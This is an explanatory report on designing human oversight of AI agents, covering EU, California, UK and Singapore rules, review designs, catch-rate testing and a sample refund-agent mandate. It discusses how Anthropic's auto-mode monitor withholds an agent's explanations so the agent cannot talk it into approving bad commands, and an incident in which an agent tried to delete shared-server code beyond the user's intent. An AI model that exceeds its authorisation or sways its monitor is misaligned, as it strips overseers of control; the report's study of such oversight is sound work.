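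None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, delayed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I of the Act, which covers AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so a firm that automates loan refusals today still has to comply with its Article 22.

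### California's rules on firing and medical care

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.

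For example, a warehouse's software scores workers on how many items they pick, and recommends dismissing one of them. Her manager checks the records and finds that her scanner was broken for two days. The score is misleading, so the warehouse may not use it to dismiss her. If the records had supported the score, the warehouse could have dismissed her, but it would have had to tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person had corroborated the result. She could also have asked for a description of the data about her that the system used.

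The statute lets the manager corroborate a score using only the data behind it, although PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes the law as requiring other evidence, such as performance reviews. She could therefore meet the requirement by checking that a low score was calculated correctly from the same faulty scanner records. A sensible employer would want her to look at other evidence as well.

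The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. Once someone has shown that the system was used in a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although officials who sue can also seek punitive damages. An employer may not use such a system to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, even if a person reviews the result.

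California's SB 1120 is stricter about who the person must be. It has applied to health insurers since 1 January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for coverage on grounds of medical necessity. An experienced claims manager without a licence may not do so, even after reviewing the full file.

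The law firm DLA Piper (2024) adds that AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity, and that the decision must consider the patient's own records, not just group data. The ban on delay affects how escalation rules should be designed. If an agent marks a request as probably unnecessary and it then waits in a queue for five days, the insurer may have broken the law before a doctor sees the request.

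The law restricts who may deny or change a request, which suggests that an agent could approve straightforward ones and send the rest to a clinician. But according to DLA Piper's summary, the law reserves every determination of medical necessity for licensed professionals, so an insurer should get legal advice before automating approvals. California is also extending this approach to treatment. CalMatters reports that under AB 1979, another of the state's 2026 bills, hospitals and clinics may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person.

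### The UK and Singapore

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law and generally allows firms to automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a British firm can't avoid these safeguards by adding a nominal approver. Ministers bring the Act into force in stages, so a firm should check that the new rules apply before relying on them.

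Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is guidance, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. A firm in Singapore can use the framework as a checklist but must still comply with the country's privacy and employment laws.

### An agent that screens job applicants

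Suppose a firm in the EU receives 1,000 applications for a customer-service job and can interview 50 people. Its agent reads the applications, scores them and proposes 950 rejections. The firm is considering two designs. In one, a recruiter approves each rejection before the applicant hears about it. In the other, the head of recruitment chooses the criteria, such as two years' experience and fluent German, and the agent sends the rejections itself.

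| Rule | Recruiter approves each rejection | Head of recruitment only sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (applies now) | Probably outside the prohibition if she examines the applications and can disagree; probably not if she only signs | Probably prohibited unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Could comply if she is competent and can override the agent | Probably falls short unless someone also monitors the agent and can reverse its rejections |

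The recruiter's approval adds little if she doesn't have time to read the applications. At five minutes each, 950 applications would take her about 79 hours. At ten seconds each, they would take under three hours, but she could do little more than glance at the score. The firm would then be paying for an approval step that might not count as human involvement.

The head of recruitment is a human in the lead, since she made the important decision of which criteria to use and may answer for the results. But she did not help decide on any particular applicant, and the GDPR gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Being in charge of the agent is therefore probably not enough to take these decisions outside Article 22.

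The firm might claim an exception by arguing that it receives so many applications that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. That argument is weak if a recruiter could read them all in two weeks. Relying on the exception for explicit consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse. Even with a valid exception, the firm would need someone who can reconsider a rejection when an applicant objects. The person who wrote the criteria could do this only if she is willing to depart from them.

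The AI Act leaves more room for her design. If she could see each rejection and the reasons for it, reverse it, and stop the agent, she might meet the oversight requirements without approving every case. She would then be on the loop as well as in the lead. But the rejections she never looked at would still be fully automated, so the problem under Article 22 would remain.

The firm also can't easily copy the insurer that lets an agent approve requests but not refuse them. The insurer can usually approve one patient's treatment without refusing another's, but the firm has only 50 interviews, so an agent that fills them all also rejects the other 950 applicants. The agent could instead sort the applications by experience, summarise each one, and let the recruiter choose whom to interview. But if she reads only the first 50 summaries, the agent has still decided which applicants she considers.

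A firm that buys the score from a software vendor still has this problem. Under the SCHUFA ruling, producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the firm relies strongly on it, and the vendor would then need its own exception. The firm should therefore ask how the vendor calculates the score and who will explain it to a rejected applicant.

In the UK, letting the agent reject applicants under set criteria would be easier to justify if the firm offers the required safeguards and the agent uses no sensitive data. California's SB 947 would not apply because it doesn't cover hiring. An earlier version would have covered it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, but the governor vetoed that version in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to requiring notices for even the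 most innocuous tools. Employers covered by the state's consumer privacy law may still face its separate rules on automated decisions.

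## Designing the human-in-the-loop role

An approval step prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the agent's errors and can stop them. Reviewers often miss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. A firm can improve on this by choosing which cases reach the reviewer, how many she handles and what she sees. It can also measure the share of errors she catches, which can't be worked out from approval figures alone.

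### Forms of review

The simplest form of human oversight is for a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. This suits decisions that are few, costly and hard to undo, such as the luxury retailer's refusals or a change to a supplier's bank details. It is expensive because the reviewer has to check every case, including the many with nothing wrong.

Escalating only the exceptions to a person suits larger volumes. The low-cost retailer might have its agent escalate every claim about damaged goods. The reviewer never sees the other cases, so the escalation rule matters as much as the reviewer. A rule based on the agent's confidence fails when the agent is wrong but its confidence is high. If it misreads the courier's record and classifies a parcel as lost with high confidence, it won't escalate the claim. A rule based on the amount or type of claim still works in that case.

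Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's commands, uses the second kind of rule. It stops the agent and brings in the user after three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Having a reviewer approve the whole plan suits long tasks whose steps mean little separately. Suppose a fire in a courier's lorry destroys 400 parcels. The agent proposes to refund all the customers, write to them and claim the money back from the courier. A reviewer who reads the plan may notice that it uses the parcel list for the wrong lorry. She would probably miss this if she reviewed 400 refunds separately, because each would look reasonable.

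The weakness is that she approves only what the plan mentions. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of a project's code. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own computer. A plan should therefore name every action that can't be undone, and the agent should ask again before departing from it.

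The firm can also review a sample of finished cases, but this cannot prevent errors in those cases, because the money has already gone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time oversight", in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from "systemic oversight", in which people use accumulated results to redesign or retrain the system. Sampling is systemic oversight. A retailer that relies on escalation still needs sampling, because otherwise nobody would look at the cases that the escalation rule lets through.

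### What a reviewer needs

A refund reviewer needs to know the retailer's rules and products, as well as how the agent tends to fail. An experienced clerk may know that customers often photograph the wrong side of a suitcase, but not that the agent sometimes reads delivery dates in the American order, with the month first.

She also needs to see the photograph, the courier's record and the customer's message, not just the agent's summary. If her screen shows only "Photo confirms damage, refund $80", she can judge whether that sounds plausible but not whether it is true.

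Anthropic designed its automated checker on this principle. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. When it included both the explanations and the results, the checker became worse at spotting commands that exceeded what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. People may respond differently from software, but a firm could test the same idea by showing its reviewers the evidence before the agent's recommendation.

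With this design, if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A human reviewer with enough time can open the record and find out.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse without her supervisor's permission and without losing anything by it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Suppose the retailer pays a bonus for clearing 100 cases a shift, and a refusal takes ten minutes of form-filling while an approval takes one click. Each refusal then makes the bonus harder to earn. The retailer could instead count the time spent on refusals as normal work and have the agent draft the form.

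### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Neither post gives the period or the number of requests covered, so the increase may not be a trend.

Such a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, just as agreeing with an accurate agent does not prove that a loan officer is. If 3 commands in every 100 are bad, a user who refuses only those 3 accepts 97%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3 in every 100 at random also accepts 97%, but lets through nearly all the bad ones. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

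Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. A plan arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, whereas a command may be a line of code whose purpose she has to guess. A user can reject a good plan because she has changed her mind, so the 39% is not an error rate. But it suggests that people who click through commands will still read something they care about.

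Testing whether reviewers notice errors requires planting one and seeing what they do. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

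Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, or trusting the agent too much, is a different problem because it can affect even the first case of the day. Fewer requests should help with fatigue, but a reviewer with automation bias needs evidence that can contradict the agent.

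Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The test probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may mainly have wanted to finish. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default for several of its plans, and it does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic's checker did somewhat worse on real mistakes in an earlier evaluation by the company, missing 17% of 52 commands that went beyond the user's instructions.

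Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the users of the two modes may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

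Frequent approval requests can also drive users to remove the approval step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start in a mode that skips permission checks. This danger differs from experienced users' greater use of auto-approval, because novices can also skip the checks simply out of annoyance. A firm that wants its staff to keep an approval step should request approval only for actions worth reviewing.

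### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Reviewers can also overturn decisions that the agent got right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines the net effect of reviewers' involvement. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

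Hedges' *g* puts results from such different tasks on one scale by dividing the gap between two average scores by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual scores. On this scale, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most resembled an approval step.

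The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combinations did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, and outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better. One group of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

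Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or picture, showed a gain of 0.19, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving or refusing a refund is a choice between fixed options.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, the combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall therefore persists with generative AI, though it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. It has not clearly grown, because the margins of error overlap with those from 2024.

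The newer analysis has weaknesses too. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude papers after a full reading. They also accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes months, few of these can have used the models that firms are adopting now.

Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Combinations of people and AI also did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the better results from dividing the work are a reason to split refund decisions between the agent and the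 clerk, instead of having both make the whole decision and giving the clerk the last word.

A firm might keep a reviewer even if she lowers average accuracy. These experiments measure performance on a task, but some mistakes are much more expensive than others. A reviewer who gets four $80 refunds wrong but stops one wrong payment of $10,000 saves the firm money overall. The law may also require a reviewer. But a firm that adds one only to improve the accuracy of an agent that already outperforms the reviewer will often be disappointed.

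### The case against relying on review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that required oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Most of the research he cites found that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice and override good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. Automation bias persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

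Green also argues that policies which assume human review works can legitimise systems that are not fit to use. Having a human reviewer reassures officials who worry about errors, so they adopt a system they would otherwise have had to improve or reject. The reviewer then takes the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from facial recognition software, the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation.

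The low-cost retailer could make this mistake with much less at stake. Suppose its agent gets 10% of decisions wrong, and a manager launches it anyway because a clerk will check everything. If the clerk catches 60% of the errors, 4% of the decisions are still wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate and no reviewer would make half as many mistakes. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of the errors, as the testers did, 8.6% of the decisions are still wrong.

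Green also objects to treating frequent disagreement as proof that a reviewer is doing her job. Some official guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions count as fully automated. In his view, an agency should fix a system that needs many overrides, or stop using it if nobody can fix it. If a firm set its reviewers a quota of refusals, many of those refusals might be wrong.

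He proposes that government agencies keep human review but justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Private firms have no equivalent of public approval, but they can require the same evidence before launching a system.

Defenders of oversight have mostly replied by trying to specify what makes it work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the criticism but considers the evidence mixed. Since laws now demand effective oversight, it tries to establish the conditions for it. It also notes the irony that people often adopt an AI system to outperform human experts and then appoint those same experts to supervise it.

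Gaube and colleagues give a fuller answer. They concede that reviewers can miss errors, introduce new ones and create an illusion of control if they have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend defining the risks, the signals a reviewer should look for, her powers and the people she can call on, and treating her as one of several layers of protection. They applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but the exercise was done on paper, and they did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors with the template.

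The two sides are closer than they first appear. Green calls the effect of better design an open empirical question and cites one evaluation in which staff overrode many errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, so they too would need evidence from each system. They and Green disagree mostly about what to do before that evidence exists. Green would keep the system out of use, which seems right for decisions about someone's liberty but too strict for $80 refunds that the retailer can correct on appeal.

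### What happens when output doubles

Even good reviewers have limited time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. A colleague normally reviewed each change before it was added to the main version of the software.

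Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI, and their main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase. The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

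| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewers approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Silence can be the right response to a small, correct change, but the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers were therefore commenting on a smaller share of changes even though each one gave them more to read.

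Software quality did not obviously fall. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to bug fixes than to new features in the following two weeks. Perhaps the missing reviews would have found little, or the AI tools caught what people no longer did. Any damage may also take longer to appear. Because their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

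Reviewers seem to have given AI-written code no less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. AI-written changes there received human review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, including those without AI, so the amount of code explains the decline better than special trust in AI does.

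Review can be even less common where no employer requires it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the completed changes that people made with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may have had no one else to review the changes.

### Staffing the refund queue

The low-cost retailer can calculate its reviewers' workload before it launches the agent. If the agent escalates 10% of 3,000 daily requests, reviewers get 300 cases a day. At four minutes each, those cases take 20 hours, so the retailer needs about three reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $1,200 a day. Each extra percentage point of escalation adds 30 cases, two hours and $120 a day.

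Three reviewers have 21 hours for 20 hours of work, so they have little slack for a busy day. If 400 cases arrive on a Monday, they can finish 315 at the normal pace. The other 85 wait, or the reviewers speed up to about three minutes a case. If the number of requests doubles permanently, as the developers' output did, and the retailer hires nobody, each case gets about two minutes.

The retailer should decide beforehand what happens to the 85. They can wait until Tuesday, or a trained colleague from another team can take some of them. The agent must not treat an unanswered case as approved, since the busiest days would then have the least review. More generally, He and colleagues recommend that firms plan review capacity together with output and choose in advance which work may go ahead without human review, so that tired reviewers don't make that choice case by case.

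Each of the three reviewers also handles about 100 cases a day, and Anthropic's testers caught very little after 50 requests. A four-minute refund case is more absorbing than a one-line command, so the reviewers' attention may last longer. If the retailer can measure how many errors they catch, it could test whether alternating an hour of reviewing with an hour of answering customers helps.

### Measuring the catch rate

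Approval figures are a poor measure. Suppose the 300 escalated cases consist of 180 damaged-goods claims, in which the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and 120 large refunds, in which it is wrong 2% of the time. About 20 of the 300 decisions are then wrong. Assuming that reviewers never refuse a correct decision, their approval rates would be:

| Catch rate | Errors they stop each day | Approval rate |
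|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 93% |
| 60% | 12 | 96% |
| 20% | 4 | 99% |

A team that catches most errors and one that misses most of them differ by only three percentage points in approval rate. In a week when the agent makes few errors, even excellent reviewers will approve 99% of its work.

The retailer gets a much clearer answer by planting errors. It takes mistakes the agent has made, changes the names and details, and puts them in the queue with the agent's usual confident summary. Reviewers should know that the retailer runs these tests but not which cases are tests. The payment system must block these refunds whatever the reviewer decides, just as approving the command in Anthropic's test had no effect.

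Five planted cases a day take 20 minutes of reviewing time and add up to 100 in 20 working days. If reviewers catch 60 of them, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Each of the three reviewers sees only about 33, so her individual catch rate is uncertain by about 17 points. A month of results can show whether the team is doing well but is too little to rank individual reviewers.

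The test result depends on which errors the retailer plants. An $8,000 refund for an $80 suitcase is easy to spot, so a test full of such cases would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The retailer should include wrong amounts, wrong customers and misleading photographs, and calculate a catch rate for each. It cannot plant a type of error that nobody has thought of, so it should also compare the results with real mistakes found through appeals and later samples.

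A test with planted errors also needs to count wrong refusals. A reviewer who rejects all 300 cases catches every planted error, and she has good reason to do so if each miss reduces her bonus. A second reviewer can recheck a sample of the refusals without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The measured catch rate can then replace the assumed 60% in the review formula.

The retailer can watch for trouble between tests. If the typical review falls from four minutes to 40 seconds and reviewers stop opening the photographs, they may be approving cases unread, or they may have become quicker with practice. Planted errors can help show which, because practiced reviewers will still catch them. The retailer should run the same check if approval is close to 100%. If reviewers are fast, approve nearly everything and miss the planted errors, the retailer should send them fewer cases or better evidence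 and test again. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the retailer would be spending $1,200 a day to stop about three errors out of 20.

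## Designing the human-in-the-lead role

The human in the lead has a real role only if they see enough of the agent's results to notice problems and can change or stop the agent. The role suits work with many similar cases, quick results and mistakes the firm can undo. It also requires someone who knows the work well, and people may lose that knowledge once an agent does the work. Studies of doctors and programmers give some evidence of this loss, but not yet that it lasts.

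### The duties

At the low-cost retailer, the head of refunds has this role. She starts by choosing the agent's goal and how to measure it. Customer satisfaction alone is a poor goal, and so is keeping refunds low, since the agent could then refuse valid claims. She could instead tell the agent to minimize the total cost of wrong payments, wrong refusals and staff time. She could estimate both kinds of error by checking a random sample of finished cases.

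She then writes the agent's mandate. In *How public-safety leaders can build trust in AI agents*, Slessor, Tang and Connolly (2026) recommend a standard template that sets out an agent's role, permitted actions, escalation triggers and compliance requirements. They work for Accenture and are writing about police and emergency services, but a refund agent needs the same entries. They also recommend limiting each agent to the data and tools its job requires.

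Her budgets and stopping conditions limit the damage the agent can do while she is busy elsewhere. She should also plan for a stop by choosing in advance which customers the reviewers will handle first. Three reviewers can decide about 315 cases a day, so if the agent is off for a whole day, nearly 2,700 of the 3,000 customers will wait.

Once the agent is running, the human lead reads its results and a sample of its cases, decides cases the rules don't cover, and changes or ends its mandate. The firm should let her stop the agent without asking anyone. If she has to file a request with the IT department and wait two days, a fault that costs $12,000 a day will cost $24,000 before the agent is stopped.

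Finally, she answers for the outcome, which means explaining what went wrong and fixing it. Slessor and colleagues recommend recording which instructions and policies were active at the time of each decision. If she raises a refund limit in April, nobody should judge a March refund by the new limit.

### A mandate for the refund agent

The head of refunds might write the following page.

| Refund agent | Mandate, version 4 |
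|---|---|
| Responsible person | The head of refunds, or the senior clerk in her absence. Either may stop the agent at any time. |
| Goal | Give customers the refunds that the returns policy allows, on the day they ask, at the lowest total cost of wrong payments, wrong refusals and staff time. |
| Measures, by type of claim | Errors in a daily random sample of 100 finished cases; share of appeals that succeed; hours until the customer gets an answer. |
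| May do alone | Read orders, courier records and customers' messages. Pay or refuse claims of up to $330 that the written rules settle. Write to customers about their claims. |
| May not do | Bar a customer, change bank details, promise anything except a refund, or alter its own limits. |
| Must escalate | Claims over $330, damaged goods, suspected fraud, appeals, any mention of injury, and any case that no rule settles. A case that nobody has answered stays open. |
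| Budget | $210,000 in refunds a day, including at most $5,000 for parcels that customers report missing. |
| Stops | Stop paying one type of claim when it reaches its cap, or when a day's sample contains two wrong payments with the same cause. Stop all payments at the daily total, or if the courier's records are unavailable. |
| During a stop | Clerks take claims from customers who have waited longest, then the largest claims. |
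| Records | For each case, log the evidence, the rule applied, the amount and the version of this mandate. |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the head of refunds renews it. |

The $330 limit is roughly where a clerk's review starts to pay for itself. The rule about two wrong payments is meant to catch faults that repeat. If a fault causes wrong payments in 5% of cases and the clerk catches 60% of them, a daily sample of 100 cases will reveal at least two on about four days in five. The rule works only if the clerk records the cause of each error.

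Because the mandate has an end date, it continues only if someone decides to renew it. Without one, the agent would keep its authority even after the head of refunds had left and everyone else had forgotten why the limit was $330.

### A week in the role

Suppose the head of refunds used to be a refund clerk. She spends Monday morning on last week's results. The samples covered 500 of the week's 15,000 cases and contained nine errors. She expected about six, and the difference could easily be chance. But in four of the nine, the agent refused customers who had bought two identical suitcases and returned one, because it mistook the return for a duplicate claim. Four in 500 suggests about 120 such refusals in the whole week, and more if the clerk missed some. The head of refunds has the agent escalate these claims until someone fixes the fault, and asks for a list of everyone it refused.

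On Tuesday she takes 40 finished cases and decides each one from the evidence before looking at what the agent did, which takes two hours and 40 minutes. She disagrees with the agent on three. In two she is wrong, because she had forgotten that the 30 days now run from delivery. In the third, the agent correctly applied a rule that makes no sense. The shop's own returns page was down, which made a customer miss the deadline, and the agent refused the customer for being late.

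On Wednesday a manufacturer recalls a suitcase because its handle can cut people's fingers. No refund rule covers an eight-month-old suitcase, so the agent escalates 200 requests by noon, which the reviewers would need over 13 hours to work through. After talking to the buying department and a lawyer, she decides to refund everyone who bought that model. She gives the agent a temporary rule and a separate budget of $72,000, enough to refund all 900 suitcases sold.

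She spends Thursday with the reviewers and goes through the planted errors they missed. She also tests a new rule for late returns on 500 old cases to see which decisions would change, and stops the agent for ten minutes to check that the switch works. On Friday she signs version 5 of the mandate, approves payments to the customers the agent wrongly refused, and sends the managing director half a page on what happened.

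All this might take 16 hours, or about half her week. Reading only the totals would be much faster, but then she would have missed the identical suitcases.

### The case for directing the agent

One change to a rule can prevent more errors than a day of approvals, because it keeps working every day after. The retailer gets 180 damaged-goods claims a day, and the agent gets 18 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors stop about 11 a day, which takes 12 hours and costs $720. If half the errors come from dark photographs, the head of refunds could prevent nine a day by telling the agent to ask for a second photograph whenever the first is too dark. The reviewers would still be useful for the other nine.

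Julie Sweet of Accenture makes a broader claim for the role. Forrester's *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine* endorses her slogan and describes the choice between leading and checking as one "between upskilling and slow-motion deskilling". The article offers no evidence that directing an agent preserves anyone's skills. Forrester, which sells research and advice, published it after Accenture hosted industry analysts for three days in Bangalore. Accenture sells both advice on reorganising and training for the people affected. One figure in the article is unflattering to Accenture. Only 13% of the 12,000 generative AI and agent projects the company has run since 2023 have scaled.

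The report by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* gives a different reason to appoint someone. It argues that firms have to manage an agent partly as staff and partly as an asset, and 76% of the executives surveyed saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. The refund agent needs a job description and regular reviews, like an employee, and a budget for upkeep and replacement, like equipment. If the personnel department handles one half and the IT department the other, nobody may notice when they conflict. For example, when the supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent's two years of good reviews may no longer be a good guide to its performance, although its name and job are the same.

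BCG sells advice on this kind of reorganisation too. In its survey, 45% of the organisations furthest ahead with agents expect fewer layers of middle management, and 29% expect fewer entry-level jobs. The head of refunds is a middle manager who learned the work in an entry-level job, so some of the firms that most need people like her for this role may be cutting the jobs where they gain the experience for it.

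### The case against

In *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, Davenport argues that agents will make mistakes and cannot anticipate everything. He describes a software company's chief executive who was predicting the "autonomous company" to a financial services firm when his demonstration video failed to play, so he had to describe it in words. Davenport doubts an agent could have managed without help. He thinks firms that teach people to understand, question and repair automated processes will be a bit less efficient but much more successful in the long run. He also warns that if every firm uses agents only to cut costs, their customers will have no jobs and no money to spend.

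A broken video is weak evidence, and Davenport admits he doesn't know how to turn people into good collaborators with agents. He co-wrote a book promoting agents, so he is not simply hostile to them. His argument also applies less to the head of refunds than his title implies, because he wants people to step in when necessary and fix the process, as she did on Monday and Wednesday. He is really criticizing a firm in which the last remaining person only signs purchase orders.

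A more serious objection is that a leader who sees only totals gets the blame without having control. Suppose the agent makes 60 errors a day. A software update then makes it wrongly refuse 30 customers a day who write in Spanish, but also prevents 30 errors a day elsewhere. The total is still 60, so the leader has no reason to act. When a newspaper finds out, she will still be the person the mandate names as responsible. Breaking the results down by language would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to do so beforehand. So she also needs to read individual cases, particularly complaints.

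Even then, she learns of most errors after they happen. That is tolerable if the retailer can apologise and compensate the customer, but not if the harm is permanent. Slessor and colleagues imagine an agent that confidently recommends releasing a dangerous person from custody, and an officer who doesn't question it. A weekly review of custody decisions would come too late to protect the next victim.

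Slessor and colleagues therefore treat "in the lead" as compatible with "in the loop". They want a person to step in for high-risk tasks, unfamiliar situations and decisions that affect someone's liberty. In one of their examples, software drafts police reports from body-camera audio, and an officer has to approve each report before submitting it. Their paper presents their own views, not Accenture's official position, but it is a better guide to the role than the company's slogan.

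### Bainbridge's ironies

The head of refunds notices bad decisions partly because she has made thousands of refund decisions herself. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied people running chemical plants and other industrial processes, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that knowledge may not last.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Operators who have watched an automatic plant for years may therefore be inexperienced at running it. They take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than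 usual.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making people write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has no good way to check those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

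She worried most about the next generation of supervisors, who would never have run the plants by hand as those supervising automated plants in 1983 had. Her "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research, and some of it applies only to physical control, such as turning a valve at the right speed. But the need to remember applies to office work too, since a refund clerk has to remember what a forged receipt looks like.

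### Doctors working without AI

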